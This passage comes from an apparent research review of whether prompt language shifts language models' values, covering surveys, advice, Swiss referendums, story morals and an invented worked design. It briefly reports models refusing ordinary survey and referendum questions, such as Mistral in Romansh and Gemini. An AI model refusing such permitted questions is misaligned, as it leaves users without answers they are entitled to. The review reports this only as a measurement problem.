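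Studies can also leave out sensitive questions. Wightman and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any question that at least one model always refused to answer. Two of the excluded questions were about respondents' left-right position and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. European respondents declined to answer these two more often than any others, so they may have been the most sensitive.

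### What remains of the claim

Models may be more accurate about cultural differences on taboo subjects than on ordinary ones. When Eriksson and colleagues named a society and asked how its people judge everyday behaviour, the models were better at ranking societies on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often respondents chose vulgarity as the main problem with a behaviour. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how much societies differ. They suggest that people write more explicitly about differences on taboo subjects, which would give models more to learn from. That would also fit the large gains on religion and the small ones on institutional trust, since people write more about how religious Jordan is than about how far Jordanians trust their civil service.

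The prompt language matters most on disputes between states whose languages carry opposing accounts, and on some questions about work and family duties. On women's rights and homosexuality, the tested models gave nearly the same answer in every language, so how badly they fit a population depends on how far its people's views are from that answer. For a conservative society, these questions could have the largest errors, and switching to the local language is least likely to help with them. It is therefore wrong to claim that sensitive questions in general have the largest language effects and the worst fit.

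## Advice, referendum votes, stories and real conversations

People ask chatbots whether to leave an unhappy marriage, how to vote or what is wrong with their business plan, and the model's values show in its replies. Hardly any of them ask it to rate divorce on a scale from 1 to 10, so if prompt language affected only questionnaire answers, it would matter to survey researchers but not to most users.

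Questionnaires can mislead even within one language. For *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler gave models a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters choose candidates, then had them vote on 48 real referendums, both in German. Eight models completed both. On the questionnaire, they generally agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. On the referendums, most were closest to centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes, though eight models are too few to detect anything but a strong link. The questionnaire has four options and a referendum only two, which may explain part of the change.

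Questionnaires also elicit opinions that a model might not otherwise give. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 WVS questions to Claude Sonnet 4. Its refusal rate was 15% when it was instructed to complete a survey and 44% without that instruction. On the 33 questions it answered in both conditions, its answers were nearly the same.

### 309,815 conversations with Claude

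The largest study of real use is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026. The company sampled conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination. The analysis had four steps:

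1. The researchers took 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (2025), an earlier study of Claude's conversations, had identified, and grouped them by hand into 339.
2. A Claude model marked each of the 339 as present or absent in each conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.
3. The researchers adjusted for task, topic and the user's values, so that a language wouldn't look warm just because its speakers more often ask for comfort.
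4. They looked for values that tend to appear together and summarised them as positions on a few axes.

Warm replies, for example, are often also encouraging and less often rigorous, so one axis runs from warmth to rigor. The table lists all four axes and the languages that stood out at each end.

| Axis | Towards the first end | Towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
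| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

"Execution" here means a focus on results and a polished, confident answer. Languages differed most on the second and fourth axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude more often joked, used polite language and praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

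The four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news article on the study, this is 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. The figure measures how well the axes describe the differences between conversations, whatever causes them, not the size of the language effect.

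The labels are another weak point. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, did the labelling. If it labels polite forms that Hindi speakers consider ordinary manners as warmth, Claude would look warmer in Hindi without treating anyone differently. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

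The comparison is also between different people's conversations, since nobody sent the same request in both Hindi and Russian. The adjustments can remove only the differences that the labels record. If Russian speakers on Claude.ai are more often professionals who want blunt criticism, and their messages don't make this obvious, some of the rigor in Russian is a response to those users rather than to the language.

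The study's main limitation is that it has no human benchmark. It measures how Claude's values vary, but can't show whether they are closer to those of Arabic speakers when Claude responds in Arabic than when it responds in English. Many of the values are also of a different kind from those in the WVS. The most common ones in *Values in the Wild* included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, which describe how to do a job well. A warmer manner in Arabic is little evidence of how closely Claude's views on divorce match those of Egyptians.

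Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to express, doesn't specify how they should vary across languages. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, which users might welcome. Or its training may work less well in languages with less data, leaving some users with a model less like the one Anthropic intended.

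The second possibility would be a quality problem, and there is evidence of one in other models. Jain and Chopra had an AI judge grade everyday advice from five open models, and the advice was consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The judge doesn't seem to have penalized Hindi itself, because English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. A model that is worse at spotting mistakes in Hindi might also look less rigorous in Hindi, and the labels couldn't distinguish that from a difference in values.

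### Advice on personal dilemmas

To isolate the effect of language, researchers must keep the request the same. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (April 2026) did this with ten dilemmas, including whether to accept an arranged marriage, give up a career after a wedding or contradict a manager. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries. The abstract mentions seven languages, but the paper lists nine. The prompts came in four versions, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". This separates the effect of the language from that of the stated country, except for Nigeria, where both language versions were in English.

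Two other AI models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Their scores correlated only moderately, at 0.575. The study averaged them and subtracted the country's WVS figure, which was on the same scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey figure.

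These gaps are much less reliable than they look. The study compares advice about an arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce, and advice about seeing a therapist with the importance of religion. The question numbers also don't seem to match their labels. The study uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce, but in the WVS questionnaire that question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. It uses question 71 for deference to authority, but that question is about confidence in the government. Several countries also have a figure of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which the study explains as the end of the answer scale. A national average could only be there if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. The models' advice may well be too individualist for many Nigerians, but this benchmark can't show by how much. The finding about Japan is no more reliable, because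 it depends on the same figures.

Comparing languages doesn't require the benchmark, because the country's figure is the same for both and cancels out. When the prompt stated the country, switching from English to the local language moved Claude's advice 0.144 points towards collectivism and Gemini's 0.139 points towards individualism. GPT-5.4's advice moved 0.094 points, which wasn't significant. Claude's shift, the largest of the three, is less than 4% of the scale. The p-values were 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini, and a standard correction for testing three models would require a value below about 0.0167. Both effects could be noise, though the opposite directions would be important if a larger study confirmed them.

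The user's country had a much larger effect than the language, but the judges may have caused some of that effect. Their instructions named the user's country, which was always the United States in the baseline. A judge might score the same advice differently for an American and an Indian.

Pourdavood avoided this problem and found that country had almost no effect. He turned the 55 WVS questions into requests for advice. For example, a question about how justifiable homosexuality is became a message from a parent whose son had just come out as gay. He sent each request to Claude Sonnet 4 in English, with and without a sentence naming one of 12 countries, such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". A Claude model then placed the advice on the original survey scale without seeing the request. A person independently scored 40 of the replies, and these scores differed from the model's by less than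 0.2 scale points on average.

Stating the country shifted the advice by an average of 0.108 standard deviations, and the shift wasn't significant for any country. Three quarters of the comparisons with survey data showed no change. When the advice did change, it moved towards the country's survey answers 60% of the time. Predicting how people in Egypt would answer and advising someone in Egypt are different tasks, so naming the country may improve the predictions without affecting the advice. Pourdavood didn't vary the language, so we can't tell from his results whether a request in Arabic would have changed the advice more.

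The prompt's language seems to change which action a model recommends. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions from an English-language forum about problems with family, friends, partners and colleagues, machine-translated them into 12 languages, and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the model had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and taking a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

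| Recommended action | English | Local language | English, told to answer as a native speaker of that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| Less direct approach | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |

Prompting in the language itself lowered the share of confrontation by 5.3 points, while asking in English for a native speaker's answer lowered it by 1.8. In surveys, naming the country usually has a larger effect than using the language. Here the persona had a smaller effect than the language, perhaps because "a native Korean speaker" is a weaker cue than a country, or because choosing an action is a different task from predicting opinions. Bad translation probably doesn't explain the gap between the last two columns. When Won and Hu kept only the questions whose translations were closest to the original, the gap kept the same direction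 in every language.

Won and Hu didn't ask speakers of these languages what they would recommend. The figures are also averages over languages as different as Arabic, Dutch and Japanese, so the drop in confrontation could reflect a general tendency of models to be milder outside English. Li and colleagues found that models were milder when they reasoned about moral dilemmas in Chinese.

### Swiss ballots in four languages

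The Swiss government publishes an official booklet on every referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so researchers can test models' decisions in these languages without translating anything themselves. Barmettler gave nine models the official summaries of 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked for a yes or a no on each. He left Gemini out of the main analysis because it refused so often.

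The table gives the results for six of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. The chance column, calculated from the yes rates, shows how often a model would give the same answer in all four languages if its answers in each language were independent of its answers in the others.

| Model | Same answer in all languages | Expected by chance | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
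|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 13% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude | 93.8% | 13% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen | 83.3% | 12% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok | 83.3% | 61% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama | 58.3% | 20% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral | 50.0% | 9% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Qwen and Grok are equally consistent, but for different reasons. Qwen answered yes to about half of the proposals, and mostly to the same ones in each language. Grok rejected nearly all of them, so its answers would often have matched across languages even if they had not depended on the text.

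GPT-5.4 may also have been consistent across languages because it had memorized the referendum results from its training text. In German, it voted with the winning side on 97.9% of the referendums. A model that has memorized a result can give the same answer in any language without weighing the proposal. Barmettler compared votes from before and after several models' release dates and found no significant drop, but the later groups were small, with eight votes each for Llama and Cohere's Command A. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the month the period ended, so this comparison can't show whether it had memorized the results.

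About 60,000 people regularly speak Romansh. Mistral's high yes rate in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers, because the model refused to answer the other questions.

The refusals also make Mistral look more consistent than it was. The study drops refused answers before checking for agreement, so if Mistral refused to answer in Romansh, the referendum still counts as consistent as long as the other three answers agree. We can work out the effect from the published figures. Of Mistral's 28 Romansh answers, about 23 were yes and 5 were no, while only 8 of its German answers were yes. The German and Romansh answers can therefore agree on at most 8 yeses and 5 noes, or 13 referendums. The study counts 24 as consistent, so Mistral must have given no Romansh answer on at least 11 of them. A Romansh speaker would have received the same answer as speakers of the other three languages on at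 most 13 of the 48 votes, or 27%.

Unlike the studies of advice, this one could compare the models with people who had faced the same decision. German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss tend to vote differently on subjects such as European integration, welfare and the military. If French prompts brought out French-speaking Switzerland's views, the models' German and French answers should differ most on the proposals that divided the two regions most, but the correlation was −0.23 and not significant. With 48 votes, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

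### The morals of 14 stories

People can take different lessons from the same story. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, tested whether models reproduce this variety. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different main languages, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people from the matching country each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. The researchers replaced about 12% of the answers because they looked AI-written, but including the original answers didn't change the main results.

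Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote morals for the same texts. In the main test, they were prompted to answer as a native speaker from the country. Other software then measured how similar pairs of morals were in meaning. One German reader of a Korean novel wrote "Fate takes strange paths", while GPT-4o's morals for it in Hungarian and Japanese were both about love and sacrifice.

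Five of the seven models wrote morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. The other two, both small models, varied more than people, but their morals were a poor match for what people wrote, so the variety was probably just error. Prompting in the local language made GPT-4o's morals more alike across languages and Gemini's less alike, but both models still varied less than people.

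Wu and Piper interpret this as cultural flattening, but differences between individuals could explain much of it. Every human moral in the comparison came from a different person, while all of GPT-4o's came from one model. On Wu and Piper's scale, morals that two people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Sharing a language raised the average by only 0.011, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A fairer test would measure how much a model's morals vary when it answers repeatedly in one language, and then how much more they vary between languages.

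In a survey with more than 2,100 choices, people from the 14 language groups preferred GPT-4o's flatter morals to human ones, including those by people from their own region. When both morals came from people, participants slightly preferred the one from their own region. On average, a moral from GPT-4o or Gemini was also closer to a person's moral than one from another speaker of the same language. We'd expect this from a model that gives a typical answer every time. Developers who tune a model on such preferences would reward the typical answer and could lose the range of readings.

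### When the same answer is the right one

In all four settings, at least some models behave differently when the language changes, so language effects aren't limited to questionnaires. But none of the studies shows a model moving closer to the people who speak the language. Anthropic's study and Won and Hu's had no human data to compare with, and the dilemma study's benchmark is too unreliable to use. The Swiss votes offered the best comparison and showed no match. In the story study, local-language prompts made the two leading models' morals less similar to people's, partly because the morals became longer and more tied to details of the plot.

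Whether a model should give the same answer in every language depends on what the user wants from it. A Swiss citizen who asks whether a proposal deserves support can reasonably expect the same assessment in Romansh as in German, since the proposal is the same. For that person, GPT-5.4's 97.9% consistency is a success and Mistral's record is a serious failure. A pollster who wants to know how French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland will vote needs answers that differ where the regions differ. GPT-5.4's consistency would make it useless for this unless the prompt also named the region.

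The two aims can conflict less when a reply's content and tone are separate. Claude could point out the same flaw in a business plan in Hindi and in Russian and offer more encouragement in Hindi, which would keep the content consistent while adapting the tone. But if the Hindi reply is warmer because it leaves out the flaw, the Hindi speaker gets worse advice. Anthropic's axes can't distinguish these cases, because both Hindi replies can count as warm.

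## What a test of cross-lingual prompting would need to show

Suppose prompting a model in Korean moves its answers about divorce towards those of Korean respondents. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the model is for. A developer who wants it to have the same values in every language would consider the change a fault, while one who wants its answers to fit local values would consider it a success. A developer who only wants it to describe Korean opinion would expect the same description in English.

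### Consistency, adaptation or description

| Aim | What the prompt language should change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the same values in every language | Wording and tone only | Cross-lingual consistency |
| Adaptation: answers that fit local values | The answers, towards the local population's | Value alignment with that population |
| Description: reporting local views without adopting them | Wording and tone only, if the question names the population | Accuracy about the named population |

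Consistency is easiest to defend where the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) added cultural details to medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 5 or 6 percentage points, though only the drop for Indigenous cues was clearly larger than noise. In several failures, models attributed symptoms to a diet or lifestyle that the question gave no reason to assume. A model that treats the prompt language as a cultural cue could make the same mistake.

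Consistent models would also be easier to check. Li and colleagues point out that current safety evaluations are based on the assumption that a model which handles a scenario correctly in English will also handle the translation correctly. That would be true of a fully consistent model. The main objection is that a consistent model still has somebody's values. Models' default answers tend to fit richer, better-educated and less religious people best, and a consistent model would give everyone else the same answers.

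The case for adaptation is that many decisions depend on what other people expect. Whether to contradict a manager in public, for example, depends partly on how colleagues will react, which the user's preferences don't determine. Yao and colleagues therefore treat cultural communities as a necessary level between one universal set of values and a separate set for each user.

People do not always share their community's values. A woman in Cairo who asks in Arabic whether to leave her husband may be asking because she disagrees with everyone around her, and a model fitted to majority opinion would favour their view. Dang and colleagues, who steer models towards countries' positions on the WVS map, acknowledge that using national averages as the reference treats a partial view as the truth.

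A model that only describes local views could help a user anticipate reactions and see how divided people are, without endorsing the majority view. But description isn't enough for a user who wants a recommendation or a draft of a difficult letter, because the model's response must favour some course of action. Description also requires accurate knowledge of local views, and current models underestimate how much societies differ.

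Adapting to the prompt language is also a problem for users whose language isn't that of their country, such as a Turkish speaker in Berlin or a Nigerian who writes in English. When recruiting over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, Yao and colleagues judged cultural affiliation from seven indicators: citizenship, ethnic group, main language, family background, where people lived, how long they had lived there, and which culture they said they belonged to. They didn't think any one of these was enough. A model that adapts to the prompt language relies on a single clue, which may not be the user's primary language.

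Prompting in the local language can only be a remedy if the aim is for a model to fit local values or describe them accurately, so a test of it should measure how closely the model's answers match those of the local population. If the aim is for the model to express the same values in every language, any effect of language on those values is a defect. Developers' guidelines don't necessarily settle which aim is right, and Claude's constitution leaves the question open.

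### Placebo cues

A drug trial compares the drug with a placebo, because patients may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to cultural prompts. Each prompt described a person to the model using one of nine kinds of cue. Four were cultural (a country, a name, a food and a word for a relative), and five served as placebos (a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number).

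Each kind had 30 cues, and the researchers combined every cue with five prompt wordings and 50 questions from each of four datasets, for a total of 270,000 prompts per model. Two datasets, on regional etiquette and on inferences that Americans and Indians draw differently, should be sensitive to culture, and the other two, on science and everyday ethics, much less so. If a model uses the cues sensibly, its answers should vary much more when a cultural cue is paired with a culturally sensitive question than in the other combinations.

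Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied about as much with placebo cues as with cultural ones. Mentioning a country or a food in the prompt changed up to 15 of Llama 3's 50 answers to science questions. In one ethics question, someone picks a neighbour's prized roses out of admiration. Llama 3 called this acceptable when the prompt mentioned a learner of the programming language Groovy, partly on the grounds that the sentence was grammatical, but unacceptable when the language was Java.

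These results show that a change in the answers isn't evidence of a cultural effect. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much the answers varied, not whether they moved towards the right population, so cultural cues may still be useful. Two cues can cause equal variation while only one improves the match. Some of the variation may also have been reasonable, since a fair number of questions in the supposedly neutral datasets turned out to be culturally sensitive. The models are now old, and all the prompts were in English.

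*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), a later test on GPT-4o and Claude, supports the distinction between the size of a change and its direction. Irrelevant "placebo" details in the prompt sometimes changed the models' ratings of texts more than demographic details did, but the demographic details changed them more systematically. The placebo details produced no notable pattern.

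The control also has to resemble the cue in other ways. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) uses three versions of each conversation. The first has culturally neutral expressions in certain slots, the second fills those slots with details from a particular culture, and the third keeps those details and adds a phrase such as "I am from" followed by the country. Because the neutral version has the same structure as the second, a difference in the answers is easier to attribute to the cultural details.

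The natural placebo for prompting in a population's own language is prompting in a language the population doesn't speak. Eriksson and colleagues came closest to this when they asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The table shows how much of the surveyed difference between the countries each model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. The middle column averages four tests, each using one language for all the countries.

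| | English | One of the four languages for all countries | Each country's own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.4 gained 0.15 when asked about each country in its own language, but about three quarters of that gain also appears in the middle column, where all the countries share a language. Without that column, the whole gain would seem to come from using each country's own language. Asking GPT-5.4 about all the countries in German gave 0.39, slightly better than using their own languages. Every model did better with the countries' own languages than in the middle column, by about 0.03 to 0.12, but the test is so small that this could be noise. The middle column is also an imperfect control, because each of its languages is the right one for one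 of the countries.

### Six requirements

Before local-language prompting counts as a remedy, its gain should meet six requirements:

1. It exceeds the change from rewording the question or reordering the options within one language. Labat and colleagues varied the format thoroughly in eight languages, but didn't compare the answers with people's. Amayuelas and colleagues averaged over many prompts and found a clear effect of language, but it didn't agree with cultural values beyond chance.
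2. It exceeds the gain from a placebo language. In one of Libovický's tests, Llama 3 matched Germans better in Czech than in German. Guey and colleagues had a good placebo in Portuguese, which moved answers on disputes between the United States and China far less than Mandarin did, but they had no survey data to show whether the movement improved the match.
3. It separates societies that share a language. An Arabic prompt with no other cue can't do this, because it is the same prompt for every Arab country. The prompt therefore has to name the country, and Arabic then has to distinguish the countries better than English does. For Algeria and Saudi Arabia, it didn't.
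4. It adds something to naming the country in English. For GPT-5, Liu and colleagues found such a gain for Japan and Vietnam, but not for Germany or Brazil.
5. It reaches underrepresented groups as well as the average. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) offers a suitable design, although it doesn't test languages. It has 23 models judge texts without a demographic profile, compares the judgments with those of each group that rated the same texts, and then measures how a profile changes each group's score. Researchers could do the same with a change of language in place of the profile.
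6. It carries over to open-ended answers. Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values they would put first in a concrete situation, so a model could match a survey and still give advice that fits badly. The studies of advice, votes and stories haven't shown a gain from local languages.

Pandey, Saha and Choudhury note in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that generating an answer is inherently harder than choosing between options, so a poor result on open-ended questions may come from the difficulty of the task and not from the model's values.

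None of the studies discussed so far tests the same gain against all six requirements. Eriksson and colleagues address the most of them, with a partial placebo, two countries that share a language, and English prompts that name the country. But they don't report whether local languages helped some groups within a society more than others, and they asked only for numerical ratings.

### A worked design

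One experiment could test most of these requirements together. It needs at least two countries with different main languages and, in each country, a large group that models usually match well and a smaller group that they match badly. The model answers for each country in English, Language A and Language B, and every prompt names the country. The scores below are invented. They are partial-credit scores against individual respondents, on a scale from 0 to 100, so each country's average is the weighted average of its groups.

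| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, well-matched group (75%) | 64 | 70 | 65 |
| Country A, badly matched group (25%) | 52 | 50 | 53 |
| **Country A, average** | **61** | **65** | **62** |
| Country B, well-matched group (75%) | 62 | 63 | 67 |
| Country B, badly matched group (25%) | 54 | 55 | 55 |
| **Country B, average** | **60** | **61** | **64** |

Switching from English to Language A raises Country A's average by 4 points. But it also raises Country B's average by 1 point, although people there don't speak it. Perhaps the model gives more neutral answers in Language A, which can raise the score for almost any population. Subtracting the second gain from the first gives a difference in differences:

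language gain for A = (65 − 61) − (61 − 60) = 3 points

The same calculation for Country B and Language B also gives (64 − 60) − (62 − 61) = 3 points. The subtraction removes any effect a language has on both countries equally. The result would also be positive if Language A only moved answers away from people in Country B, so the plain gain, here 4 points, must be positive too.

A researcher who looked only at the averages would report a success in both countries. In Country A, however, the gap between the groups grows from 64 − 52 = 12 points in English to 70 − 50 = 20 points in Language A. The average rises because three quarters of the people gain 6 points, while the group that already had the worse match loses 2. In Country B, Language A leaves the gap at 8 points, so the placebo doesn't explain the change:

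change in the gap for A = (20 − 12) − (8 − 8) = 8 points

Country B has a milder version of the problem. The badly matched groups in both countries gain 1 point from Language B, so Country B's group benefits no more from its own country's language than people who don't speak it do.

Some groups are harder to predict because their members disagree. This lowers a group's score in every language, so comparing the group's scores across languages mostly removes the effect. Partial credit rewards a model for repeating a typical answer, so the researchers should also report how closely the model's distribution of answers matches each group's.

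Testing whether the model can distinguish societies that share a language requires a third country, C, whose people also speak Language A. Suppose A and C differ by 20 points on a typical survey question, but the model's answers for the two countries differ by 6 points whether the prompt is in English or Language A. In that case, prompting in Language A has moved the model's answers towards those of the language's speakers in general, without making them more specific to Country A.

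As in the Egyptian study, the number of questions matters more than the number of answers. If the language gain varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, its standard error is 3.7 points with 30 questions and 1.4 with 200. A gain of 3 points would be indistinguishable from noise with 30 questions and just detectable with 200. With ten wordings, two orders of the options, two countries and three languages, 200 questions require 24,000 prompts, a small fraction of the number Mukherjee and colleagues used. Researchers can score the same answers against each group, so comparing groups requires no extra prompts.

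To test open-ended answers, the researchers could turn some of the questions into requests for advice and ask people from both groups about the replies. They should ask which values a good reply would put first, as well as which reply people prefer. Yao and colleagues warn that preferences mix agreement on values with other qualities, such as fluency. A model that writes poor sentences in Language A could otherwise seem to have the wrong values in that language.

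### Bilingual people's answers can change too

This design relies on people giving the same answers in any language. If their answers change with the language of the question, part of a model's language effect might match a real effect in people, and the benchmark would depend on the language of the survey.

The best-known evidence comes from *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014), which asked people to imagine a small train about to kill five people. They could stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In the larger of two experiments, with 725 participants, 18% chose to push him when they read the dilemma in their native language, and 44% did in a foreign one. When they could instead save the five by switching the train to a track where it would kill one person, about 80% did so in either language. If people had answered more randomly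 in a foreign language, the foreign-language figure should have been closer to 50%.

Culture doesn't explain the difference, because the experiment tested native speakers of Spanish and English in both languages. Native Spanish speakers chose to push the man 19% of the time in Spanish and 47% in English. Native English speakers did so 18% of the time in English and 40% in Spanish. If Spanish brought out Spanish-speaking norms, it should have moved both groups in the same direction. Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language weakens people's emotional reactions. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, replicated the footbridge result but found that weaker emotions didn't account for it. They propose instead that people have less access to their knowledge of social and moral norms in a foreign language.

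Later work suggests the typical effect is much smaller than 26 percentage points. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants. The effect averaged 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.32 for personal dilemmas like the footbridge one. For judgments of everyday behaviour it averaged 0.12, and they concluded there was no effect.

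Several recent experiments found no significant change in people's choices between languages. *Revisiting the moral foreign language effect* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 255 Chinese-English bilinguals on 14 dilemmas and found no significant difference. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) also found none in two preregistered studies, although in the first study people using a foreign language took longer, felt less confident and changed their minds more often.

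Sacrificial dilemmas are also unlike most survey questions. Hu and colleagues cite in passing a finding that may be more relevant to surveys: people can be more prone to acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, in a foreign language. That could distort answers to the many survey items that ask whether people agree.

The problem is probably minor for national averages and more serious for minorities. The WVS requires translations only into a country's larger languages, so many members of smaller linguistic minorities probably answer in a second language. Suppose this shifts their answers by 0.12 standard deviations, and one standard deviation is a quarter of the answer scale. Their average answer would then move by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they make up a tenth of the sample, the national average would move by only 0.003. But the minority's own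 shift of 0.03 is about as large as the gains from local-language prompting in recent models.

Whether the effect of language on people's choices is that large depends on how they learned their languages. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect among 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age, as is common among linguistic minorities. But Hu and colleagues cite other work in which Italian regional languages such as Venetian changed people's choices, even though speakers learn them in infancy.

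Researchers could test whether language changes a particular group's survey answers by randomly assigning its bilingual members to take the survey in one of their languages. If the answers hardly differ, either version can serve as the benchmark. If they differ, a model that gives the same answers in both languages would match these people less well than one whose answers change as theirs do.
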